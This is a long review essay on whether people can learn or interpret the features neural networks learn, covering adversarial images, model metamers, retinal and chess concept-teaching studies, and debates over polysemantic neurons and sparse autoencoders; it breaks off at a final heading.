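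The choice of image mattered just as much. For each of ten categories, Dujmović and colleagues compared the fooling image that people considered most like the category with the one they considered least like it. People's agreement with the network was well above chance for the first set and below chance for the second, though the network was equally confident about both. They also made new static-like images and asked people to pick which of three matched a label. People did no better than chance overall, or on any single image.

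Zhou and Firestone anticipated part of this criticism. They distinguish between looking *like* something and looking *to be* that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one, but a network that has to pick a label cannot make this distinction. On this reading, people and networks may respond to some of the same resemblances, and the network errs because it has no "none of these" option. This is plausible for the bagel, but it doesn't explain the labels networks give to static in which people see no resemblance.

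Zhou and Firestone also found that people became more accurate over the eight trials with the static-like images in their study, and suggested that training might help people decipher them. However, every trial showed all eight images, so people may have improved partly by ruling out images they had already chosen.

The two groups also disagree about the role of eyesight. Zhou and Firestone point out that some adversarial changes are too faint for the eye, or even a computer screen, to register, so failure to read those images is not evidence about human concepts. Dujmović and colleagues reply that the same algorithm produced both the readable and the unreadable images, and that networks also make mistakes after changes to an object's colour or pose that anyone can see. Each side is right about some of the images. Neither has shown that people can describe the features involved, because picking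 a label from a short list is much easier than describing them.

Images that many networks labeled the same way were not easier for people to read. Dujmović and colleagues selected 20 images to which at least nine of ten networks gave the same label. When the alternative labels were tempting, a person and a network had only about a 10% chance of agreeing, while two networks had more than a 90% chance. The networks thus agreed on labels that people rarely chose, but those labels need not reflect a concept that is useful for real objects, because all ten networks had learned from the same collection of photographs and none had learned what to do with abstract patterns.

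### Changes too small to notice

People can respond to a pattern without being aware of it. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, tested this by showing people two altered copies of the same photograph. In one experiment, the photograph might show an omelette, with one copy altered to make neural networks more likely to call it a cat and the other to make them more likely to call it a truck. The researchers asked which copy looked more like a cat or, on other trials, more like a truck. People could look for as long as they liked.

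The changes altered each colour value by at most 2 to 16 levels out of 255. In three experiments of this type, each with nearly 400 participants, people chose the same image as the networks slightly more often than chance, typically by 3 to 7 percentage points. With the smallest changes in the experiment with two target categories, people's choices matched the networks' on 52% of trials, compared with 85% for a network that was not used to make the changes.

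Because the two copies came from the same photograph and the question changed, people could not have succeeded just by choosing the more distorted copy. So the effect is good evidence that human vision registers something of what the networks detect. But 52% is very close to guessing, so a person would learn practically nothing from looking at one image. A researcher testing one person would need about 2,400 trials to distinguish 52% from 50% by the usual statistical standard.

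Veerabadran and colleagues attribute the shared sensitivity to complex statistical regularities in natural images. Convolutional networks and transformers both produced changes that influenced people, so the effect doesn't depend on one architecture. In a direct comparison, people preferred the transformer's images, whose changes more often followed the edges of objects. This fits Springer and colleagues' suggestion that some apparently invisible features are faint details of familiar patterns.

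Changes to a picture influence how people categorize it far more when they are designed with a network trained to resist attacks than with a standard one. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) altered pictures using standard and robust versions of one network. They showed people each picture for a fifth of a second, then asked them to choose among nine kinds of animal. At the largest size of change the researchers focused on, changes designed with a robust network stopped people from naming the original category about 90% of the time. When the researchers aimed for a particular new category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing. Changes of the same size from a standard network had very little effect.

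These alterations were much less subtle than the changes to the omelette. They were up to ten times the limit used in training the robust network, and people typically needed changes about twice as large as a robust network did to be misled as often. Even so, comparing the two kinds of network shows that training can move a network's features into a range that people perceive, as the enforced-invariance view would predict.

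### Images that match only inside a network

Vision scientists call two lights metamers if they are physically different but have the same effect on the eye, as pure yellow light and a screen's mixture of red and green do. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers for networks. They recorded a network's activity at one layer in response to a photograph, then adjusted random noise until it produced almost the same activity at that layer. Every later layer then matched as well, so the network gave both images the same label.

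If the network discarded only the information that people also discard, people should be able to recognise the metamer. Feather and colleagues asked about 20 people per experiment to sort metamers into 16 categories. Metamers from early layers closely resembled the original photographs. People's accuracy fell steadily with later layers and was close to chance at the last layers of standard networks. Many of those images looked like noise. Networks trained to recognise spoken words gave a similar result, with metamers that sounded like noise.

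Training without labels did not make the metamers recognisable to people, and neither did training on repainted photographs, although the latter makes networks rely more on shape. A network can therefore rely on shape, as people do, and still treat noise as equivalent to a dog. Training on adversarial examples made the metamers easier to recognise, while training on random changes of the same size did not. But metamers from the last layers of robust networks were still harder to recognise than photographs, and among 25 robust networks, those that resisted attacks better did not reliably have more recognisable metamers.

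To test whether the problem lay with the human observers, Feather and colleagues showed each network's metamers to the other networks. The other networks also generally failed to recognise late-layer metamers from a standard ResNet50. Across 219 layers of various vision networks, the metamers that people recognised most easily were mostly those that other networks recognised. Since other networks failed as well as people, most of the mismatch seems to come from quirks of individual networks rather than from real patterns that people cannot perceive. Training on adversarial examples made the metamers easier for both people and other networks to recognise, so it apparently removes some of these quirks.

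Metamers are only indirect evidence about whether people can interpret a feature. A description such as "dogs' ears" might predict a feature's activity almost perfectly on ordinary photographs but fail completely on metamers, which activate the feature just as strongly even though nobody can see an ear in them. Whether the feature counts as interpretable then depends on which images the description has to cover.

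Feature visualisation can hide this problem, because researchers often add a rule that favours smooth, natural-looking pictures. Feather and colleagues found that such a rule made a standard network's metamers easier to recognise, though less so than adversarial training did. Part of what looks human-like in these pictures may therefore come from the rule rather than the network.

If the mismatch comes from quirks of individual networks, matching several networks at once should reduce it. In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) adjusted each image for several networks, cycling through them in short turns. With four convolutional networks, the late-layer metamers showed recognisable objects. The researchers report that networks recognised late-layer metamers about 42% of the time on average, whereas the rate in earlier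 experiments was usually below 20%. The method worked less well for transformers, and robust transformers produced natural-looking images that other networks often failed to recognise. The evidence that the images became more human-like comes from the researchers' own inspection and automatic measures, not from a formal test with people.

Individual people might have similar quirks, but researchers cannot yet make human metamers in the same way, because nobody can adjust an image until it produces a chosen pattern of activity in someone's brain. *MAME* describes a way to explore metamers with feedback from human observers, which could eventually help. Feather and colleagues doubt that these quirks are inevitable, because several changes to training and architecture reduced them in networks.

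### Images that divide robust networks

Robust networks look fairly human-like in tests with altered photographs, but they can still draw category boundaries in different places. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each labeled differently by two of four robust networks. One network might confidently call a picture a lion while another called it a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each picture.

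The four networks agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on pictures designed to make pairs of networks disagree. The average had to be 50%, because whenever one network in a pair agreed with a person, the other disagreed. But in the researchers' simulations, a network that sorted images as people do scored at least 85%. None of the four agreed with people much more often than the others, even on pictures that all ten people labelled the same way.

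Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 robust networks that they had not used to make the pictures. On average, these networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3%. Larger or more robust networks did not do reliably better. The networks agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time. If they had shared a non-human way of sorting the pictures, they should have agreed with one another more than with people.

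That result depends on how the researchers chose the images. Reznik and colleagues made pictures that divide networks, which probably lowered agreement even among networks they had not targeted. Dujmović and colleagues selected images on which networks agreed, and found that people usually did not agree with the networks. So networks can share responses that people lack, and individual networks can also have their own quirks. Neither set of images can show which is more common in ordinary photographs.

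## Attempts to teach experts what a network knows

Researchers have tried to teach the features a network has learned to eye doctors and chess grandmasters, to find out whether people could still learn them. These experts know their material far better than most volunteers in laboratory experiments.

### Sex from photographs of the retina

Ophthalmologists routinely examine photographs of the retina, the layer at the back of the eye, but they knew of no visible difference between men's and women's retinas. In 2018, Poplin and colleagues reported a network that told them apart with an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.97. This means that, given a randomly chosen man's photograph and a randomly chosen woman's, the network has a 97% chance of giving the man's a higher "male" score, compared with 50% for guessing.

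Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, trained a network with software that required no programming and reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.93. The network identified sex correctly in 86.5% of photographs from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and in 78.6% of those from a London eye hospital. Among hospital patients with a healthy fovea, the centre of sharp vision, the figure was 85.4%. If the network had relied on a quirk of the Biobank collection, it would probably not have done so well on the hospital photographs. But both sets came from Britain and from cameras by the same manufacturer, so this is only a moderately hard test.

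Ophthalmologists suggested many cues that a network might use to tell sex from retinal photographs. *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues, 2020) tested one possible cue, a mosaic pattern in the retina. In each cell of a woman's body, one of the two X chromosomes switches off at random, which might leave such a pattern. People with Turner syndrome have only one X chromosome, so a network that relied on the mosaic should not recognise them as female. Dieck and colleagues rejected the idea because their network labelled 33 of 36 people with the syndrome as female.

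The researchers then covered parts of each photograph with grey squares to see which parts affected the network's answer. The area around the optic disc, where the blood vessels enter the eye, mattered in 80% of cases. After inspecting hundreds of photographs, they noticed that the angle between certain vessels differed between the sexes.

An online tutorial taught this sign to 210 people, who practised on 50 photographs with feedback and then classified 50 more without it. They averaged 54%, and the best scored around 70%, compared with 82.9% for the network. Dieck and colleagues concluded that the network was using additional features that remained "unknown or even unconceivable to us".

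### From the network's cues to five signs

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, used a network's cues to form hypotheses. They trained a network on retinal photographs, looked at heat maps of the areas that affected its decisions, and generated versions of photographs that the network classified as more male or more female. The "male" versions gained thick, vessel-like tubes and a sharper optic disc.

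The researchers used these pictures to draw up 14 hypotheses about measurable differences between the sexes. Nine held up in 100 new photographs, and five of those held up again in another 400. In men, the visible vessels had a greater total length, more branches and more junctions, and covered more of the upper outer quarter of the retina. The area around the optic disc was also darker.

The differences were small. Men averaged 349 junctions and women 333, but the standard deviation within each sex was about 55. The difference in the number of branches shrank from 1.07 standard deviations in the first 100 photographs to 0.27 in the next 400. The second test was essential because choosing the most promising results from a small sample tends to exaggerate them.

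Delavari and colleagues then taught the signs to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs. Participants saw photographs of a man's and a woman's retina side by side and had to pick the man's. Before the lesson, the ophthalmologists were right 51.6% of the time and the others 52.0%, no better than chance. The lesson took about 15 minutes and consisted of a presentation on the signs and 50 practice pairs with feedback. Afterwards, the ophthalmologists scored 65.9% and the others 66.2%.

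The ophthalmologists' average gain was 2.63 times the typical spread of scores between people (effect size d = 2.63, p < 0.001). This shows that the improvement was consistent, but they still got about one pair in three wrong.

Years of experience with retinas gave the ophthalmologists no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this with a study by Biederman and Shiffrar on sexing day-old chicks, a skill that seemed to require long practice. Novices did as well as professionals once they had learned a simple distinguishing feature, so the difficulty in that case lay mainly in finding the feature.

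### How much the signs explain

A network's AUC is its expected score at picking the man from such pairs, so it can be compared directly with the participants' scores. Delavari and colleagues' own network had an AUC of 0.66 on one set of photographs and 0.73 on another. They consider the participants' 66% consistent with people having learned everything the researchers had extracted from the network.

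But this network had learned from only 3,306 photographs, while Poplin and colleagues used almost 1.8 million. Their network reached an AUC of 0.97, and people's improvement over chance was about a third as large. An AUC of 0.97 is a demanding standard, since networks do worse in some populations. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, obtained an AUC of only 0.80 with a varied group of clinic patients.

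Equal scores also don't show that people and the network used the same cues. If the measurements follow bell curves, the number of junctions, the most informative of the five signs, would identify the man in only about 58% of pairs. All five together would reach about 65% if they were independent, but four describe the same vessels. People may therefore have picked up other cues during practice, or the test photographs may have shown clearer differences. Since everyone received both the presentation and the feedback, the study cannot separate their effects. It had no untaught group, though practice alone is unlikely to explain a gain of 14 percentage points on a test without feedback.

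Measurement software can extract more information than people can judge by eye. In *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026) used 42 measurements of healthy eyes from 1,653 residents of the Japanese island of Kumejima. A statistical model that added up the evidence from these measurements to predict sex had an AUC of about 0.80. Women tended to have more oval optic discs, vessels closer to the fovea and a greener area around the disc.

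These signs probably have a biological cause. In the group's earlier work, a model based on such measurements correctly identified children's sex 56.3% of the time at age 8.5 and 73.1% at 11.5, and an artifact of photography would be unlikely to become more informative around puberty. Yamashita and colleagues suggest that sex hormones may be responsible.

The measurements account for about two thirds of the gap between chance and 0.97. This is only a rough guide to how much people understand, because the two figures come from different populations. The rest could come from unmeasured signs, or from combinations of known signs that a model of this kind misses. Yamashita and colleagues say that the specific features behind the network's predictions remain elusive. The result from the measurements matters more than the 66% for Ayonrinde and Jaburi's optimism about what people can understand,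 because their principle allows people to use tools.

### Finding concepts in a chess program

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be accurately predicted from the program's internal activity, although it was never trained on human games. This supports the natural abstraction hypothesis, with the caveat that AlphaZero and human players share the same rules and goal.

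In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They started with positions in which two versions of the program, one slightly stronger than the other, chose different moves. AlphaZero chooses a move by combining its network's output with a search through possible continuations. For each position, the researchers compared the continuation it chose with worse ones from the search.

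They represented a concept as a direction v in the network's activity, and found it by solving this problem:

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the network's activity at step t of the preferred continuation, z⁻ₜ is its activity at the same step of a worse one, and v · z measures how strongly the concept is present. The direction v represents something the better plan has more of. Reversing the inequality finds something the better plan avoids, such as the loss of a piece. The quantity ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of v's entries. Keeping it small tends to make most entries zero, which helps exclude irrelevant information.

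Many directions found this way represent familiar ideas or apply to only one position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice. The first filter tested whether another network could learn the concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same best move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it to imitate the final version on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

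The second filter tested whether each concept was novel. The researchers tried to reconstruct the concept's direction from the main patterns of network activity in AlphaZero's games, and then from those in grandmasters' games. They kept the concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the better reconstruction, no matter how many patterns they used.

The first filter removed 97.6% of the candidates and the second removed 27.1% of the remainder, leaving 17 or 18 of every 1,000. Schut and colleagues link the first figure to the rule for choosing a student, so the rejected concepts may still have been teachable. Earlier versions may already have learned some of them. The novelty score is indirect, because a player could understand an idea that rarely appears in recorded games.

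### What four grandmasters learned

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
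|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept because it had so few participants. Only one grandmaster studied each concept, so a difference of one or two puzzles could easily be due to how hard the puzzles were.

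The study describes no comparison group of players who studied other positions or nothing at all, so the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely with top players, who routinely look for ideas that aren't obvious. In their own experiment, student networks trained on a concept's positions also improved on random positions. Studying a concept can therefore improve play in general, which is why a comparison group would have helped.

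One concept shows how hard these ideas are to describe. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further, provoking Black to advance a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the defence of Black's king, which later made it worthwhile for AlphaZero to give up its queen. Another puzzle for the same concept involved an unusual pawn advance in front of White's king. The researchers describe the concept only loosely and concede that it isn't clear exactly what the examples have in common. The grandmaster who studied it still improved from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

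If that improvement was real, someone partly learned a feature that nobody can yet describe precisely. Conversely, people in Malhotra and colleagues' experiments on feature blindness failed to learn cues that could have been explained in a single sentence. Whether people can learn a feature from examples is therefore a separate question from whether anyone can describe it in words.

### Race in medical scans

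Radiologists have had less success with another signal, the patient's race. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict whether patients had described themselves as Asian, Black or white. In identifying Black patients, networks trained on chest X-rays from one source had AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98 on X-rays from other sources. Networks also did well on CT scans and, to a lesser extent, on mammograms. Radiologists generally believed that such scans did not reveal a patient's race.

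The researchers tested several possible explanations. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of only 0.55, and breast density combined with age gave 0.61. Combining age, sex, disease and body build gave at most 0.65. Clipping the brightest parts of the X-rays, to remove information about bone density, left the AUC at about 0.95. The AUC fell to 0.75 for a network trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases, so disease may contribute. But balancing a dataset usually requires discarding images, which could also lower the score.

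Networks could still detect the signal in severely degraded images. When the researchers filtered out the coarse structure, networks still did well on images that radiologists could not recognise as X-rays. They did slightly better than chance on images of 4 by 4 pixels. A ninth of the image was usually almost as informative as the whole, and no single region was essential.

This pattern suggests that the networks use many weak, overlapping cues instead of one hidden feature. Gichoya and colleagues say a combination of features could be partly responsible, but they could not isolate any that explained the networks' success. They also stress that race is a social category, with more genetic variation within races than between them. There may therefore be no single concept for a radiologist to learn, even if each cue makes sense by itself. The combined cues might be useful only for predicting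 a socially defined label.

Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022) later studied such indirect cues in more than 500,000 heart ultrasound videos from two medical centres. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, they concluded that confounders, meaning other differences between the groups of patients, play a part in predictions of age, sex and race. Confounders are a plausible explanation for some of the signal in X-rays too, but ultrasound is a different kind of image, and Gichoya and colleagues had already ruled out several obvious confounders as the main cause.

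Signals that doctors overlook can also be medically useful. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* gives the example of networks that predict patients' pain from knee X-rays and could help reduce unexplained racial disparities in pain.

### Why a failed lesson proves less than a successful one

Gichoya and colleagues' result does not prove that the pattern is beyond human reach, because they looked for the cue without trying to teach it. They could have shown radiologists hundreds of labelled scans with feedback, even without knowing what the cue was. If the radiologists had improved, at least part of the signal would have been learnable. If they had not, the reason might have been too little practice, poor examples or a cue visible only with measuring software.

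The retinal studies show how much results can depend on the lesson. The 54% average in 2020 understated how well people can learn to tell the sexes apart, since a different lesson produced 66% three years later. Part of the difference comes from the test, because the later group chose between two photographs, which is easier than classifying one. Under standard statistical assumptions, 66% on pairs corresponds to about 61% on single photographs, which is still better than 54%. Neither result shows the limit of what people could learn with months of training.

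A success is stronger evidence, but only about the feature that people learned. Both successful studies selected features likely to be teachable. Delavari and colleagues could test only hypotheses they could put into words, all of which were about parts of the eye that already had names. Schut and colleagues kept only concepts that another network could learn. People learned 8 of 13 such concepts, but that doesn't mean they could learn the same proportion of everything AlphaZero knows.

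Researchers also need to check that people have learned the network's feature and not another one that gives similar scores. They can compare people's answers with the network's image by image, including the mistakes. Dieck and colleagues found no significant correlation between how confidently people and the network classified photographs correctly. The two may have relied on different cues, although people who are mostly guessing would also show little correlation.

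A failure to teach people a feature would be more informative if the same teaching method had already worked for equally faint or complex features. Researchers would also have to try several ways of teaching and give people descriptions, measuring tools and plenty of time. Failure under these conditions would not prove that the feature is beyond human reach, but it would be much stronger evidence than any of these studies provides.

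## How the method of analysis affects what looks uninterpretable

Some features may have looked senseless, or been hard to teach, only because researchers divided the network badly. Researchers can also produce components that have clear labels but reflect little of what the network learned.

### Neurons with several meanings

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several kinds of input with no obvious connection. The best-known example is a neuron in the image network InceptionV1 that responds to animal faces and car fronts. Anthropic (2023) cited it as a reason to think that individual neurons are not natural units for human understanding. Cammarata now interprets it as a detector of pointy objects.

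The usual explanation has been superposition, in which features outnumber neurons and have to share them. For example, a hypothetical network with two neurons might have to represent three topics.

| Topic of the text | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 4 | 3 |
| Tax law | 4 | −3 |
| Chess | −5 | 0 |

A researcher who collects the passages that most activate neuron A will find recipes and tax returns, and no sensible description covers both. But the two neurons together distinguish cooking, tax law and chess. Cooking lies in the direction (0.8, 0.6), tax law in the direction (0.8, −0.6) and chess in the direction (−1, 0), each with a strength of 5.

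This arrangement works only if the topics rarely occur together. A passage about both cooking and chess would produce the sum of their activity, (−1, 3). This sum has a strength of only 1 along either topic's direction, so the network could easily miss both.

### How a sparse autoencoder separates them

A sparse autoencoder tries to find such directions automatically. It measures the network's activity along each of a large set of directions, keeps the few strongest results, and adds them back together to reconstruct the original activity. Training adjusts the directions to make the reconstruction more accurate. One common version solves this problem:

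minimise ‖z − Σ cᵢdᵢ‖², with at most k of the strengths cᵢ above zero

Here z is the network's activity, each dᵢ is a direction and cᵢ is its strength. Suppose k is 1 and the autoencoder has already learned the three directions in the example. For the cooking passage, it measures 4 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.6 = 5 along the cooking direction, 1.4 along the tax direction and −4 along the chess direction. It keeps only the largest value, 5, and 5 × (0.8, 0.6) gives back (4, 3) exactly. For the tax passage, it keeps only the tax direction. The autoencoder therefore splits neuron A's puzzling response into two readable components.

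In a real model, nobody knows how many directions to look for. Ronge and colleagues note that the largest autoencoder in *Scaling Monosemanticity* had about 34 million components, and that Anthropic believed a complete set would be orders of magnitude larger. They add that Anthropic did not define "complete" precisely.

A larger autoencoder isn't necessarily more faithful to the network. Suppose a network stores three colours and three shapes as six separate features. An autoencoder with spare components might instead learn all nine combinations, such as red circles and blue squares. Each component would have a clear label, but the list would misrepresent how the network stores the information.

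Confidence in the components that autoencoders find faded in 2024 and 2025, according to *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*. Different teams decomposed the same model and got different results. A component that seemed to mean "God" might also respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to religion. A component that appears in one decomposition but not another may be a product of the autoencoder.

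### The 2026 dispute over neurons

These problems led some researchers back to neurons. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) gives a technical reason to expect neurons to matter. Some layers of a language model, called MLP layers, apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so the computation treats neurons differently from every other possible direction. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that these neurons are as sparse a set of features as the components of sparse autoencoders.

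In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* went much further, arguing that most neurons are readable as they are. A neuron in a modern language model can have positive or negative activity, and the two signs may respond to different things, so Cammarata judged each sign, or "pole", separately. In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and about 2% to 4% were not yet understood.

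Cammarata attributes most of the apparent mixing to recursive generalisation, the essay's term for how a neuron gradually comes to respond to neighbouring cases during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

In other cases, a neuron looked like an arbitrary mixture only because the researcher couldn't read the input. *I Can See Everything* quotes Cammarata's example of a neuron that mostly responded to "pr" but also to some Bengali and to web addresses in Base64, a code that turns data into strings of letters and digits. The decoded addresses contained "pr" words, and the Bengali also fitted the pattern when translated.

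In InceptionV1, by contrast, the difficulty came partly from the network itself. Cammarata at first found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. After some ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same training data and model size, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than neurons that combined unrelated things, as superposition would predict.

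The best evidence that the method matters comes from GPT-2 XL, an old language model. In 2023, when Cammarata worked at OpenAI, an automated project could interpret only 1.7% of its neurons. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata, working with modern AI tools, now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500. The model had not changed, so the whole increase must come from the tools, the people and the standard they applied, though it is unclear how much comes from the standard. *I Can See Everything* warns that the 1.7% and the 90% are not directly comparable, and the same caution applies to the 70%.

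According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples are still polysemantic. For example, the history of the "do it yourself" neuron explains how the phrases came to share a neuron, but nobody who knew only that it detected "iy" would predict that it also responds to "do it yourself".

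A neuron doesn't need a single meaning to be interpretable. If the list "iy, diy, do it yourself" correctly predicts when the neuron is active, the neuron is interpretable by the definition used here. The dispute over what counts as one concept therefore matters less than whether a description predicts the neuron's activity.

*Darkness Visible* (2026) identifies 27 neurons in a language model that can be read individually, apparently because they direct the flow of information. It classes about 3,040 others as entangled and recommends sparse autoencoders for those. This result differs so much from Cammarata's that "the share of interpretable neurons" means little unless the test for interpretability is stated.

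### What a neuron adds to the output

A neuron can look senseless if researchers examine only what activates it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from an Anthropic research programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) instead examined what neurons contribute to the model's output. An active MLP neuron multiplies one fixed list of numbers by its activity and adds the result to the residual stream, a running total that later layers use as input. Shone and Dunlap interpreted these contributions as words and concepts, and tested the interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

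One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was active for a question about a password-cracking tool and another about the Gospels. The topics have no obvious connection, but the neuron contributed the word "John" to both answers. The tool is called John the Ripper, and the fourth Gospel is traditionally attributed to John. An automated description based on the neuron's inputs did not mention the name.

In the cases they sampled, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron that contributed one concept in one passage and an unrelated one in another could pass this test, though it would fail Cammarata's, so the result doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have only one meaning. Both studies found that arbitrary mixing is less common than researchers had thought, but their percentages measure different things.

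The interpretations also have some practical value. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap picked neurons according to what activated them and what they contributed. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### How a good label can miss most of a feature's activity

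A label based on a feature's strongest examples can be wrong about the rest. Suppose a feature is active on 10,000 passages. The 100 strongest are all about coffee, but only 10% of the other 9,900 are. The label "coffee" looks perfect to anyone who checks only the strongest examples, but it fits just 1,090 of the passages, or about 11%.

Ronge and colleagues named their study after a similar case, a "coffee" feature that also activates on coffins. They were trying to reproduce Anthropic's results with publicly available autoencoders for Llama 3.1. The two words begin with the same letters, so the feature may respond partly to spelling. If so, the label "coffee" accurately describes only some of its activity. Anthropic's researchers had acknowledged that features might have further meanings hidden in their weaker activity.

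A neuron with several meanings can look uninterpretable because the method of analysis gives it only one label. *NeuronScope* (2026) criticises automated methods that force a single description onto such neurons, because the result is often a vague generalisation that fits none of the meanings closely. For example, a method might label a neuron "words and phrases in various contexts" when two precise descriptions would have covered it.

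Whether the weak activity matters depends on how much the model uses it. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the specialised "expert" parts of the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence therefore seems to come from its strongest activity, which is also the easiest to describe. This answers the coffee example well, at least for average performance, but a small average rise in error could still hide serious damage to some rare behaviour.

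The result also comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same 2.9% limit. Across Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token (a word or part of a word) fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has many more neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

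Someone could understand every one of those neurons and still not know how they produce the next word together. Nanda similarly says in the Hindustan Times article that a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a dangerous plan when it is active at the same time as one for socks.

### Readable components in untrained networks

A description can also predict a component's activity accurately without revealing anything the network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of those models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers.

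A language model described each sampled component from examples of its activity. To test the descriptions, the researchers marked words in other passages, and a language model used the description to judge whether the marked words activated the component. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. In a control, the researchers gave each word a new random code every time it appeared, so the components had nothing consistent to respond to, and scores fell almost to chance.

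Autoencoders can find readable components even in random networks, probably because much of the readable structure is already in the text. A random network still turns the word "river" into similar activity each time, so an autoencoder can find a component for "river" even though the network has learned nothing about rivers. Heap and colleagues found that components from random networks tended to respond to only one or a few words. In trained networks, later layers had components that responded to more varied words, as one would expect of more abstract features.

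The difference between trained and random networks is easier to detect in some settings. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that interpretability scores clearly separated the two in networks with a single layer, and Heap and colleagues found a wider gap in their smaller models. In chess, Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is unusual because many of its meaningful units are individually rare, which suits a method that looks for rarely active components. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare.

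These results weaken one argument for the natural abstraction hypothesis. A large share of readable components shows that a network has learned human concepts only if the share is clearly higher than in an untrained network. The components should also be more abstract than single words.

### Structure that may not be a feature at all

All of these methods assume that there are features to find, but some of a network's abilities may not depend on separately stored features. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished explicit representations, such as a rule written in a book, from tacit ones, which exist only in how a system behaves. A chess program might always move its knights legally because many small processes combine to produce legal moves, without any part of the program representing the rule for knights.

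Dennett argues that some knowledge must be tacit because explicit representation cannot explain everything. If a player consults a mental picture of the board to choose a move, something still has to choose the move from the picture. If that process consulted another picture, the same problem would arise, so at some point a mechanism has to act without looking anything up.

A network might also have a distinct component with a clear job that doesn't correspond to anything recognisable in the input. Many computer programs, for example, contain a counter that records how many times they have repeated a step. If a language model had a similar component, the passages that activated it might have nothing in common. A researcher would have to understand the whole procedure to see what the counter did.

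Researchers could interpret the counter with a different method, but tacit knowledge would leave them no single component to interpret. Either could make a network look full of alien concepts when it had none. It is hard to test how common tacit knowledge is, partly because researchers can stretch the word "feature" to cover almost any mechanism they find. A clear example of tacit knowledge would be a mechanism that performs a known function but that nobody can usefully break down into operations on separate directions.

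### Telling a poor method from an uninterpretable feature

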